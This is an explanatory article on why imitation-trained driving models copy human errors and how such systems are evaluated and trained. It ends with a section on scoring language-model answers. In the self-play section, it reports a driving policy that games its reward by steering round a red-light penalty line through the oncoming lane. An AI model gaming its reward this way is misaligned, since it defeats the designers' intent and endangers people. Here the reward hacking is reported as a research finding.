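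Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that TransFuser, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator, averages between speeds. The program that supplied its training data used only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), but TransFuser predicted speeds across the whole range between them. This sometimes helped, because the model slowed down when a green light might turn red or a cyclist might cut in, which gave it more time to react.

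Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version that gave each speed a separate probability. When the car always drove at the most probable speed, it had 1.25 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.70 for the original output. When it drove at the probability-weighted average of the four speeds, the rate was 0.83. If the model gives 29 km/h a probability of 70% and stopping 30%, for example, the most probable speed is 29 km/h but the average is about 20. Using the average therefore takes some account of a less likely but important possibility that is lost when the car drives at the most probable speed. The average of two speeds is still a speed at which a car can drive, but the average of two routes round an obstacle may not be a usable route.

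Averaging also complicates the stop-sign calculation. Suppose a model predicts one speed by minimising squared error, and the drivers who don't stop roll through at 8 km/h. It would predict 4 km/h with a weight of 199 on each full stop, and still about 1.3 km/h with a weight of 1,000. No finite weight would make it predict a complete stop, although a model that assigns probabilities to separate actions would give stopping the highest probability at any weight above 199.

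A model can also rely on a cue that accompanies an action without causing it, which researchers call causal confusion. Suppose the recordings show a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking almost perfectly, but a model that brakes only when the lamp is on will not brake for a pedestrian, because the lamp stays off until somebody brakes.

Jaeger and colleagues found a related shortcut in several CARLA models. Navigation software gave the models target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The recorded path always passed through these points, so the models learned to steer towards the next one. If a car had left its lane, this helped it return when the point was nearby. But when the point was beyond a bend, steering towards it could make the car cut the corner and enter the opposing lane.

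This failure arises mainly because the cue and the correct path coincide throughout the recordings, not because drivers rarely take the correct action. More recordings of the same kind would therefore reinforce the shortcut. Examples in which the two differ would help, and so can changes to the model. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced a component that discarded spatial information, the car completed 93% of the route, up from 84%.

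Drift begins with a small error that takes the car somewhere the recorded drivers never went. The model has no examples of what to do there, so its next prediction may be worse and take the car further away. DriveGPT's training method allows this because the model predicts each step from the driver's recorded positions during training, but from its own predicted positions when it generates a path. If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error that starts this drift at each step and takes ten steps a second, the chance of at least one such error in a minute is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

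Drift involves an extreme form of rarity, because skilled drivers seldom wander out of their lane and their recordings contain few recoveries. Extra weight can amplify the recoveries that exist, but even a weight of 199 has no effect on a recovery that was never recorded. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their own weights also can't produce a behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

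Developers can create some of the missing examples. In the simulator, Jaeger and colleagues added a second camera whose position and angle changed at random, and adjusted the recorded path so that it led back from the new viewpoint. These extra views reduced their improved model's collisions with fixed objects from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. An older version that received only commands such as "turn right" completed just over half of its route with or without them.

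### The US investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 cars. The document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports involved a car entering a junction against a red light or moving into an opposing lane. Drivers must supervise FSD at all times, so the regulator is also examining whether they had enough warning to intervene.

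By December 2025, the number of reports had grown to 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under a federal crash-reporting order and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the causes of any crashes, the number of miles driven with FSD and a description of how the system works. It also asks whether the cars perceived signals and lane markings correctly in those crashes and whether what they perceived conflicted with the map.

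NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of Tesla's answers from 19 January to 23 February 2026. Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand and expected to ask for more time. The records came from a keyword search that returned many unrelated items, so their number is not a count of violations.

The traffic-violation investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, in which the regulator looks for signs of a possible defect. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the next stage, an engineering analysis, means there is enough information to suggest a real and significant problem. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists the investigation's opening but no upgrade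 or closure. In March 2026, the regulator upgraded a different investigation, into how FSD handles glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility.

The violations alone do not show that imitation caused them. Most drivers stop at red lights and stay out of opposing lanes, so a model that matched human frequencies should usually do the same. Rolling through a stop sign is different, because the unlawful action may be the common one. A car could also run a red light because it failed to detect the signal, used an incorrect map or relied on a misleading cue. Some complaints allege that the car displayed the wrong signal. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the location contributed. The regulator understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

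The reports also don't show how often the violations happen, because they don't include the distance driven or a comparison with human drivers. Showing that FSD learned the violations by imitation would require connecting them to its training data. For example, Tesla could check whether FSD breaks a rule more often at junctions where the recorded drivers broke it more often, or retrain a model without the recordings of unlawful driving and see whether the violations become rarer.

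Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't isolate the cause of school bus violations. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the regulator opened a query on 9 November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may pass school buses displaying flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix, though the company also said it had received no citations since March 2026. Waymo's system has a different design from Tesla's, but it too learns from recorded driving, so violations by both companies' cars could come from imitation, faulty perception or both.

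## How driving systems are taught and tested on correct behaviour

Engineers must decide how to measure good driving before they can train a model to drive better than the people it learned from. The easiest measure to compute uses the recorded driver as the standard, as imitation does.

### Distance from the recorded path

Average displacement error, or ADE, is the average distance between the positions a model predicts and the recorded car's positions at the same moments. If ŷₜ is the predicted position at time t, yₜ is the recorded one and T is the number of moments compared, then

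ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

Any recording of a drive supplies the reference path, so nobody has to label the data. But a low error only means that the model's path is close to the one a particular driver took on one occasion.

Suppose a driver travels straight ahead at 10 metres per second and passes a parked van with half a metre to spare. In one predicted path, the car brakes steadily and stops after 20 metres, well short of the van. In another, the car keeps the recorded speed but runs 0.8 metres closer to the van and hits it.

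| Time | Error of the safe stop | Error of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.25 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 seconds | 5 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 seconds | 11.25 m | 0.8 m |
| 4 seconds | 20 m | 0.8 m |
| 5 seconds | 30 m | 0.8 m |
| Average (ADE) | 13.5 m | 0.8 m |

The safe stop has almost 17 times the error of the crash. Stopping there may inconvenience other drivers, but both errors would be the same if the model had detected a hazard that the recorded driver missed.

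Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found a similar reversal with real models at Waymo. On 10,000 recorded examples, a model trained by pure imitation predicted the human driver's positions more accurately than their final model did, but the final model drove far better when each controlled a simulated car. Researchers call the comparison with recordings an open-loop test, because the car never follows the model's predictions. In a closed-loop test, the model's movements determine what it sees next, so small errors can make the car drift.

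### Rule checks and human ratings

In a simulator, a program can count collisions, red-light violations and departures from the road. The CARLA simulator's driving score combines penalties for these infractions with the share of the route completed. PDMS, a rule-based measure that needs less computation, scores a single predicted path on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress.

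These checks are limited by their rules and data. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that PDMS needs the positions and future paths of everything nearby, which are hard to record for a flock of birds. PDMS also penalises leaving the road, although partly leaving it may be the right way to avoid a crash.

Their alternative, which Waymo released as a public dataset, uses human ratings. It contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because the situations are rare. In one sample of about 6.4 million miles, an automated search kept 6,888 miles, and people then kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. (The right response may still be common, as with hard braking before a red light.)

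In each rated segment, raters first find the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A motion-prediction model proposes up to 64 paths from that point, and a selection step usually reduces them to fewer than 12. The raters choose three different paths, at least one of them good, and score each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a path has several faults.

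The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's predicted position with each rated path after three and five seconds. A prediction within a set distance of a path receives that path's rating. Further away, the score falls to

rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the error as a multiple of the allowed distance. A prediction that misses a path rated 10 by 1.2 times the allowed distance therefore gets about 6.3. The program uses the best-scoring path at each time and averages the two results, with a minimum of 4.

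This fixes one of the two problems in the van example. If the raters gave passing the van 10 points and stopping 8, the safe stop would score 8 instead of being counted as a large error. But at 10 metres per second, the formula allows a sideways error of about 0.95 metres after three seconds and 1.7 metres after five. The path that hits the van is 0.8 metres from the one rated 10, so it would also score 10.

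Under the same tolerance, a predicted path that rolls through a stop could receive the full rating of a path that stops completely. For a path that starts at 5 metres per second, the allowed error along the road is 2.75 metres after three seconds. Assuming gentle braking and acceleration, a car that halts for one second ends up about 2.4 metres behind one that rolls through at walking pace.

Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, average displacement error (ADE) and the rater score had only a mild positive correlation. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs but a much lower rater score than most other models, while HMVLM ranked near the top on rater score despite a worse ADE than many. Both rankings come from comparisons with fixed paths, so neither shows how the models would drive in a closed loop.

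### Adding examples of bad driving

Bansal and colleagues had about 60 days of continuous driving data, but it contained no real collisions, so they created the missing examples by altering recordings. A program shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new point, to the original end. From most of these paths, the car learns to return to its lane. In some, it hits another vehicle or leaves the road. The researchers kept those too, and added extra losses to penalise these outcomes.

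The collision loss uses a map of the scene divided into W × H small squares. B(x,y) is the model's estimate of how likely its own car is to occupy a square, and Obj(x,y) is 1 if another object is there and 0 if not:

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x,y) · Obj(x,y)

This loss rises whenever the model positions its car so that it overlaps another object, whatever the recorded driver did. A similar loss penalises leaving the road. Bansal and colleagues gave altered examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the model wouldn't learn to swerve. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples.

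Each version was tested in several situations, with 20 variations of each. The final model hit a parked car in 10% of the parked-car tests, while earlier versions did so about half the time. When started out of position on a bend, the final model always recovered and the pure imitation model never did. Behind a slow car, the final model tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road in two of the 20 variations.

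Every version, including pure imitation, did well at simple stop signs. The recordings came from what the paper calls expert driving, and those drivers presumably stopped. This suggests that choosing whose driving to record can remove the stop-sign problem without changing the training method. Tesla also collects data from selected drivers, and its *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that trained operators have driven nearly 2 million miles in Europe, supplying high-quality training data.

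Even data from good drivers can contain misleading cues. Bansal and colleagues warn that a model given its own recent motion may learn to stop at a sign only if it is already slowing down. Such a model would never stop when its own outputs control the car. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples, then tested the final model on 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop signs. It responded correctly in both cases.

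### Rewards for good driving

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different movements, and those that score higher become more probable. Lu and colleagues combined it with imitation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). According to *DriveDPO* (2025), their method, BC-SAC, starts with a policy (a model that chooses actions) trained by imitation, then fine-tunes it in a simulator built from real driving data. The imitation training spares the model from having to learn steering and braking by trial and error.

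Many newer systems apply the same idea to vision-language models. *FocusDrive* (2026) samples several plans for one scene, scores each with PDMS and compares it with the others. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of plan i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the plan's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of plans with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

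At the stop sign, this method could sample eight plans and give a reward of 1 for a full stop and 0 for a roll. If exactly one plan stops, its advantage is about +2.65, and each roll's is about −0.38. The calculation doesn't use the rate at which human drivers stop, so the full stop no longer has to outweigh 199 rolls. But the model has to produce a full stop before the reward can reinforce it. A model that stops 0.5% of the time includes at least one full stop in only about 4% of its groups of eight. In the other 96%, every plan gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

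The choice of reward matters just as much. None of the five parts of PDMS checks for a full stop at an empty junction, and the progress part may favour rolling through. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) bases its reward on explicit traffic rules instead. A proposed action scores +1 for each rule it satisfies, −1 for each rule it violates and 0 for each rule that doesn't apply. The reward averages the scores of the rules that apply, adds a small bonus for the share of them satisfied and subtracts a penalty for departing from the recorded driver's action.

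That penalty can outweigh the rule. If a stop-sign rule is the only one that applies and the recorded driver rolled through, rolling through scores −1 with no imitation penalty, while a full stop scores +1 plus the bonus minus the penalty. The full stop scores higher only if the penalty is less than about 2, so whether the car obeys the sign depends on the weight the designer chooses.

Waymo's leaderboard allows a rough comparison of rewards. Three models on it use language models from the Qwen2.5 family and reason in text before producing a path.

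| Model | Reward used in reinforcement learning | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Rater Feedback Score | 7.986 |
| HMVLM | No reinforcement learning | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | ADE | 7.556 |

Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved both Poutine and AutoVLA, but Poutine much more. The table doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because the three models also differ in training data and in how they reason. Poutine was also trained on the same measure used to rank it, so some of its lead may reflect a better fit to that measure rather than better driving.

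Closed-loop results are more convincing on this point. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that all the earlier methods it compares on a set of long CARLA routes had a 0% success rate, even with large-scale imitation learning. Reinforcement learning in the simulator then improved its vision-language-action models on every measure. Drift has more time to develop on a long route, so pure imitation should do especially badly on this test.

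### Learning to drive without human examples

Self-play uses no human recordings. Copies of one policy drive all the moving cars in a simulator and learn from rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained such policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 simulated vehicles in each 200-metre square. They rewarded the policies for moving, staying in the lane and reaching points along a route, and penalised them for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. Their transformer policy trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving in 8 to 10 days.

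The policy learned some lawful behaviour without a specific reward for it. In 127 of 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, it turned from the correct lane. The policy had no reward for yielding to pedestrians, but it let people already on a crossing go first 85% of the time, mostly by driving behind them, and drove across in front of them the other 15%. It stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

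The policy also had no reward for yielding at stop lines. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a give-way line and did not want cars to halt at an empty junction. They then set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, even though the line was on the side road. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the yielding in only one scene. The researchers conclude that the tests provide no evidence that the policy uses the lines.

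The training set-up may explain this. It did not directly penalise ignoring a line. A line could still have helped two cars settle who goes first, but only if both treated it as a signal. Because every moving car ran the same policy, the cars could settle priority from positions and speeds and had little need for the lines. On a real road, a driver with priority expects the car at the line to wait, and a policy that does not follow this convention could cause a crash.

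The policy rolled through stop signs in CARLA too. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, no other vehicle was present or the policy didn't need to interact with one. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy wasn't trained on human driving, so it couldn't have learned these violations from people. A reward for progress and a penalty for collisions are apparently enough to produce them.

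Penalising a policy for breaking a rule doesn't guarantee that it will learn the intended behaviour. At red lights, the simulator penalised cars for crossing a line that covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of 110 violations, the policy drove round the line through the oncoming lane. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. Most of the other violations occurred because CARLA's rules, unlike the training rules, also penalise a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

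Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with about ten times as many parameters, had almost no stop-sign violations on the same CARLA tests. Its driving scores were 92 to 99, while the Tartu transformer's were 17 to 29. Sisask and colleagues couldn't determine whether Gigaflow had a penalty at stop lines, because its published description is contradictory. It is therefore unclear whether the policy needs more training or a specific reward to fix the problem. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded, which makes such a reward hard to design.

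### Conditioning on good outcomes

Reinforcement learning can also be much closer to ordinary sequence modelling. Engineers record the total reward, or return, of each drive and train a model to predict actions from the situation and the return. On the road, they give the model a high return as input, and it predicts the actions that go with it. This resembles applying Bayes' rule at the stop sign, where conditioning on correctness raised the probability of a full stop to 1.

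The method goes wrong when the outcome depends on more than the car's own action. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions. The first leads to a return of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second to 6 or 4. The second is better on average, by 5 to 0. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, the model's probability for the first action, given a return of 10, is

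(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

When the model is conditioned on a result of 10, it always gambles, because only the gamble ever produced a 10. Conditioning on a good result in this case also selects the occasions when the driver was lucky. Luck played no part in the stop-sign example, because the driver alone determined whether the stop was lawful.

In traffic, good luck often means that another driver cooperates. Villaflor and colleagues simulated a car following another. The car ahead brakes hard half the time and speeds up the other half, with no warning of which. The return increases with distance travelled and drops by 100 for a crash.

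| Method | Runs without a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100% | 58.0 |
| Conditioned on the highest recorded return | 50% | 28.5 |
| Conditioned on the best recorded controller's average return | 100% | 68.9 |
| Choosing the best worst case | 100% | 78.5 |

The model conditioned on the highest return crashed every time the leading car braked. Conditioning it on a lower return prevented the crashes, but the car then drove too cautiously when the road ahead was clear. Finding a good target return took manual tuning, which would be difficult without knowing the traffic in advance.

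The last row shows the researchers' own method. It trains one model to predict the car's possible behaviours and another to predict how the surroundings might respond. The program evaluates every combination and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted result is best. In the example with two actions, the worst results are −10 and 4, so it picks the second.

The advantage was smaller in more realistic simulations. On one set of CARLA routes, the new method successfully completed 96.3%, compared with 95.3% for imitation and 92.0% for the model conditioned on the highest return. Results varied enough between runs to make this order uncertain. On a harder set, even the optimistic model averaged a higher driving score (63.4) than imitation (51.7). Optimism is most dangerous when another driver's choice is unpredictable and a wrong guess causes a crash.

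### Law, custom and measured safety

Rewards, ratings and penalties all require a decision about what correct driving is. Law and local custom can differ at stop signs, and some Tesla drivers prefer the custom. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some complained about full stops after regulators had ended the rolling-stop function. One said the full stops made the drive less natural, and another was using the system less because of them. Other users switched the system off to exceed the speed limit, or because they worried about annoying the drivers behind them.

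These interviews support a practical case for driving the way surrounding traffic does. A car that behaves as others expect may be easier to drive near, and a system that obeys the law can't improve safety if drivers switch it off. But the participants came from online Tesla communities, so their views may not be typical even of Tesla owners. Some also had the opposite complaint, that the car ran stop signs and red lights.

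Tesla makes a similar case for speed in its European submission, which asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. As evidence, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected samples in which FSD was already exceeding the detected limit with other vehicles nearby. It then excluded slow traffic, which left 680 samples, and the car exceeded the median speed of surrounding vehicles in only 12 of them.

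This shows that FSD rarely drove faster than most of the traffic. It doesn't show how far the car was above the limit or how often it exceeded it, because only samples in which it did so were included. Tesla argues that the feature corrects for limits the car has misread. If so, many of these speeds may have been lawful, which could be checked against the limits on the actual signs. Other cars' speeds can't show whether they were lawful, for the same reason that ADE can't reveal a recorded driver's mistake. As more cars match the median speed of traffic, their own speeds also affect that median.

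The case for following the law is that it gives strangers a shared expectation. A pedestrian at a crossing doesn't have to guess whether an approaching car follows local habit, and a driver on the main road can rely on the car at the line to wait. The Tartu policy shows what can happen without that expectation. Legal rules also stay the same even when most drivers break them, and a program can check many of them. But following a rule literally can be wrong in an emergency, such as when a car has to leave the road to avoid a crash, so a lawful system still needs exceptions.

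A third standard is to count crashes and accept whatever driving style produces the fewest. In North America, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. The company acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The comparison also measures FSD with a supervising driver, who may prevent some crashes.

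Estimating crash rates also takes a great deal of driving. Tesla reports no collisions due to FSD's performance in 993,940 miles of European testing. When no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which here is roughly 3 per million miles. Tesla's figures for manually driven cars in Europe are 0.5 to 1.9 collisions per million miles, depending on the road, so a human-driven fleet could easily have had none over the same distance.

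Testing particular manoeuvres produces results sooner. On fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests and 99.5% of 652 school-zone tests. Stop signs had the second-lowest pass rate of 24 types of test. A test counted as a failure only if the safety driver intervened, so a slow roll that the driver tolerated could have counted as a pass.

For the stop sign, obeying the law is the better default, because stopping takes only a few seconds and may help the car notice pedestrians and cyclists it would otherwise miss. But training on a reward still requires a number for how much a violation matters. On the scale Waymo's raters use, a rolling stop loses 2 points, the same as a lawful path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress.

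## Scoring whether a finished answer is correct

A program can judge whether a car stopped legally by comparing its speed with the traffic code. Most answers in language can't be checked that simply, so a program has to estimate p(correct|x,y), the probability that answer y is right for question x, from other evidence. The common methods differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
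|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | The question, the answer and the model's token probabilities | The probability of that exact string, sometimes corrected | Rare wordings, long answers, shared errors |
| Self-assessment | The question, the answer and a request to judge it | The probability of the reply "True" | Confidence in wrong answers that sound plausible |
| Internal-state classifier | The numbers inside the model after it has processed the question and answer | A score from 0 to 1 | Needs labelled answers, may fail on new kinds of question |
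| Trained verifier | The question and one or more finished answers | A score for each, or a choice | Accepts more wrong answers as the number of samples grows |

### One meaning in several wordings

Output probability is the score that takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes it. But the model assigns a separate probability to each wording of the same answer. Suppose a model is asked which North American country has the most people, and it answers "United States" 25% of the time, "USA" 20%, "The United States" 15%, "U.S." 10% and "Canada" 30%. The right answer has 70% of the probability in total, but "Canada" is the most probable string, so a program that ranks strings by probability picks Canada.

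A program that samples freely can count different wordings of the same answer together, as in a majority vote, but it can't do this when it has to choose from a fixed list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't on the list but takes probability away from "Whirlpool bath".

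Their correction divides the answer's probability by its probability without the question:

score(y) = p(y|x) / p(y|x₀)

Here x₀ is a short neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:". If "Cup" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.0005 after the neutral prompt, its score is 2. If "Whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.000001, its score is 200, although it is only a fifth as likely as "Cup" after the question.

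By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(y|x)/p(y) equals p(x|y)/p(x). Since p(x) is the same for every option, dividing by p(y) makes the program rank answers by p(x|y), the probability of the question given the answer. This removes the effect of the prior p(y), which biased GPT-4's cipher decodings towards common text.

To show whether removing it helps, the table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five of the 16 test sets. "Average per token" is another correction, which divides the log-probability by the answer's length.

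| Test set | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Dividing by the prior was best or equal best on 10 of the 16 sets for this model. Its failures included ARC Easy and HellaSwag. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases from science lessons, so a common phrase was more likely to be right. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong options, and many of them are strange in themselves. The division removes the information that would help identify them.

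Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition between wordings caused the trouble. In COPA, a model chooses, for instance, whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the questions so that the model scored the same sentence, "the bar closed", after each option. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, but in the reversed direction "the bar closed" scored about −12 after either version. This example fits the explanation better than the overall scores do. Raw probability did better on the reversed questions for only four of eight model sizes, equally well for one and worse for three. The reversed sentences read less naturally, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

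Researchers still use the division. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies it to survey questions, because the model favoured the reply "very important" before it was given any particular question.

Dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt can't correct an error that many people share. Suppose the question is how much of the brain people use. The myth, "ten per cent", has a probability of 60% after the question and 0.1% after a neutral prompt, while "virtually all of it" has 5% and 0.05%. The myth scores 600 and the correct answer scores 100. The division adjusts for how common an answer is in general, but not for how common it is as an answer to this question.

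### Length

Output probability also penalises long answers, which is how empty translations came to be the most probable. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.2 per token scores 0.04, while a five-token answer with 0.5 per token scores about 0.031, even though each of its tokens is much more probable. Averaging per token reverses the order, giving the longer answer 0.5 and the shorter one 0.2.

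Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging works partly because it also corrects for rarity. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly similar frequency and to break rare words into several pieces, so the number of tokens is a crude measure of how unusual a text is. But averaging can favour longer answers, because predictable filler raises the average. "Canada, which is a country in North America" may well have a higher average than "Canada", though it is no more correct.

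### Probability and grammaticality

Linguists argued about whether probability can measure correctness long before there were large language models. In 1957, Noam Chomsky offered the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody had a reason to say it, yet speakers recognise it as grammatical, unlike the same words in reverse order. He wrote that a ranking of word sequences by their statistical resemblance to English would have "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list", in a passage quoted by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*

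Researchers who test language models mostly avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Critics object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. They argue that if probability measured grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

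Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should exist, even for an excellent model. They write the probability of a string s as

P(s) = Σ P(s|m,g) · P(g|m) · P(m)

where m is the message that somebody wants to express, and g is 1 if they express it without a grammatical error and 0 if they don't. Imagine one message that is 100 times as common as another, and a particular slip that occurs 2% of the time. The common message with the slip has a relative probability of 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the rare message without any slip has about 1. GPT-2 behaves this way with moons, giving "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people usually write about one moon. In a minimal pair, the message is nearly the same on both sides, so what remains is mostly the difference in grammar.

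Researchers tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For unpaired English sentences, they measured the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 0.5. That chance was at most 0.75 for each of five scores based on probability, including those corrected for length and word frequency. When each grammatical sentence was compared with its ungrammatical counterpart, the same models scored the grammatical one higher about 80% of the time.

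Rare words might make even a matched comparison less reliable. To test this, White and Arase (2026) generated 67 types of minimal pair for *FreqBLiMP*, using common, rare and very rare words. One pair with very rare words is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman". The second is ungrammatical because "loll" can't take a person as its object. From the most common words to the rarest, the log-probability of the grammatical sentences fell by an average of 2.58 per word, which is a factor of about 13 if the logarithms are natural. Accuracy in choosing between the sentences started at 76% to 79% and fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points across seven base models.

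So a fixed probability threshold would reject many correct sentences because they contain rare words, but comparing the probabilities of two sentences still mostly works when both contain rare words. Accuracy fell most where the choice depends on knowing something about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object or whether a noun refers to a woman. In these cases, the model also has little to learn from when the word is rare.

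Candidate answers to real questions usually differ in wording, length and subject as well as in correctness, and the model may be more used to one style of writing. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. When they scored models by the probabilities each gave to authentic answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on historical text chose correctly on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, and a general model with 72 billion parameters on 10.8%. But the historical models couldn't compete with commercial ones at writing their own answers.

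### Word frequency inside the model

Some of the pull towards common words has a simple form inside the network. A language model's last step multiplies a vector, its final internal state, by a matrix that has one row for each token. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in that space that reproduces how often each token occurs in ordinary text. The prediction then splits into two factors:

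p(w|context) ∝ f(w)^λ · L(w)

Here f(w) is the general frequency of token w, L(w) depends on the context, and λ measures how much the frequency counts. If a comma is 1,000 times as common as the word "invited", the frequency factor favours the comma by 1,000 to 1 at λ = 1, by about 2 to 1 at λ = 0.1, and not at all at λ = 0.

In coherent text, λ is high at the start of a passage and falls as the context becomes more informative. It jumps back up when the text switches to a different article. Larger models generally have a lower λ. This fits the cipher experiments, where the prior mattered most when the model could compute least from its input.

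Liu and colleagues also reduced λ while a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, solved school arithmetic problems. One problem was about sharing cookies at a birthday party. With λ at its normal value, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then divided the cookies among the four, leaving out the host. The word "invited", which leads to counting the host, had a probability of 16% but ranked below the comma and "and". With λ at 65% of its normal value, "invited" ranked first and the model answered correctly.

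On 1,536 problems, this setting removed 14.3% of the errors, raising accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Eight other models also improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant for only two of the nine models. Since the researchers tried many settings for each model, the best setting would probably show some improvement by chance.

General word frequency also explains only a little of what models choose. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 language models in 96 categories, such as deserts and trees. The most common answer was also the one with the highest general word frequency in only 14 categories. Its average share was 63%, compared with the 12% it would have had if the models had answered in proportion to word frequency. Models answer "Sahara" because it is the usual answer to a question about deserts, and p(y|x) measures how usual an answer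 is for a given question.

### Asking the model for a verdict

A program can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of the reply "True" as the score. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named this score P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. "USA" and "United States" can both score 0.95, so a rare wording need not lower a correct answer's score.

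"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports tests of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. The larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples. Adding these examples improved calibration more than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a P(True) of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick out the correct answers.

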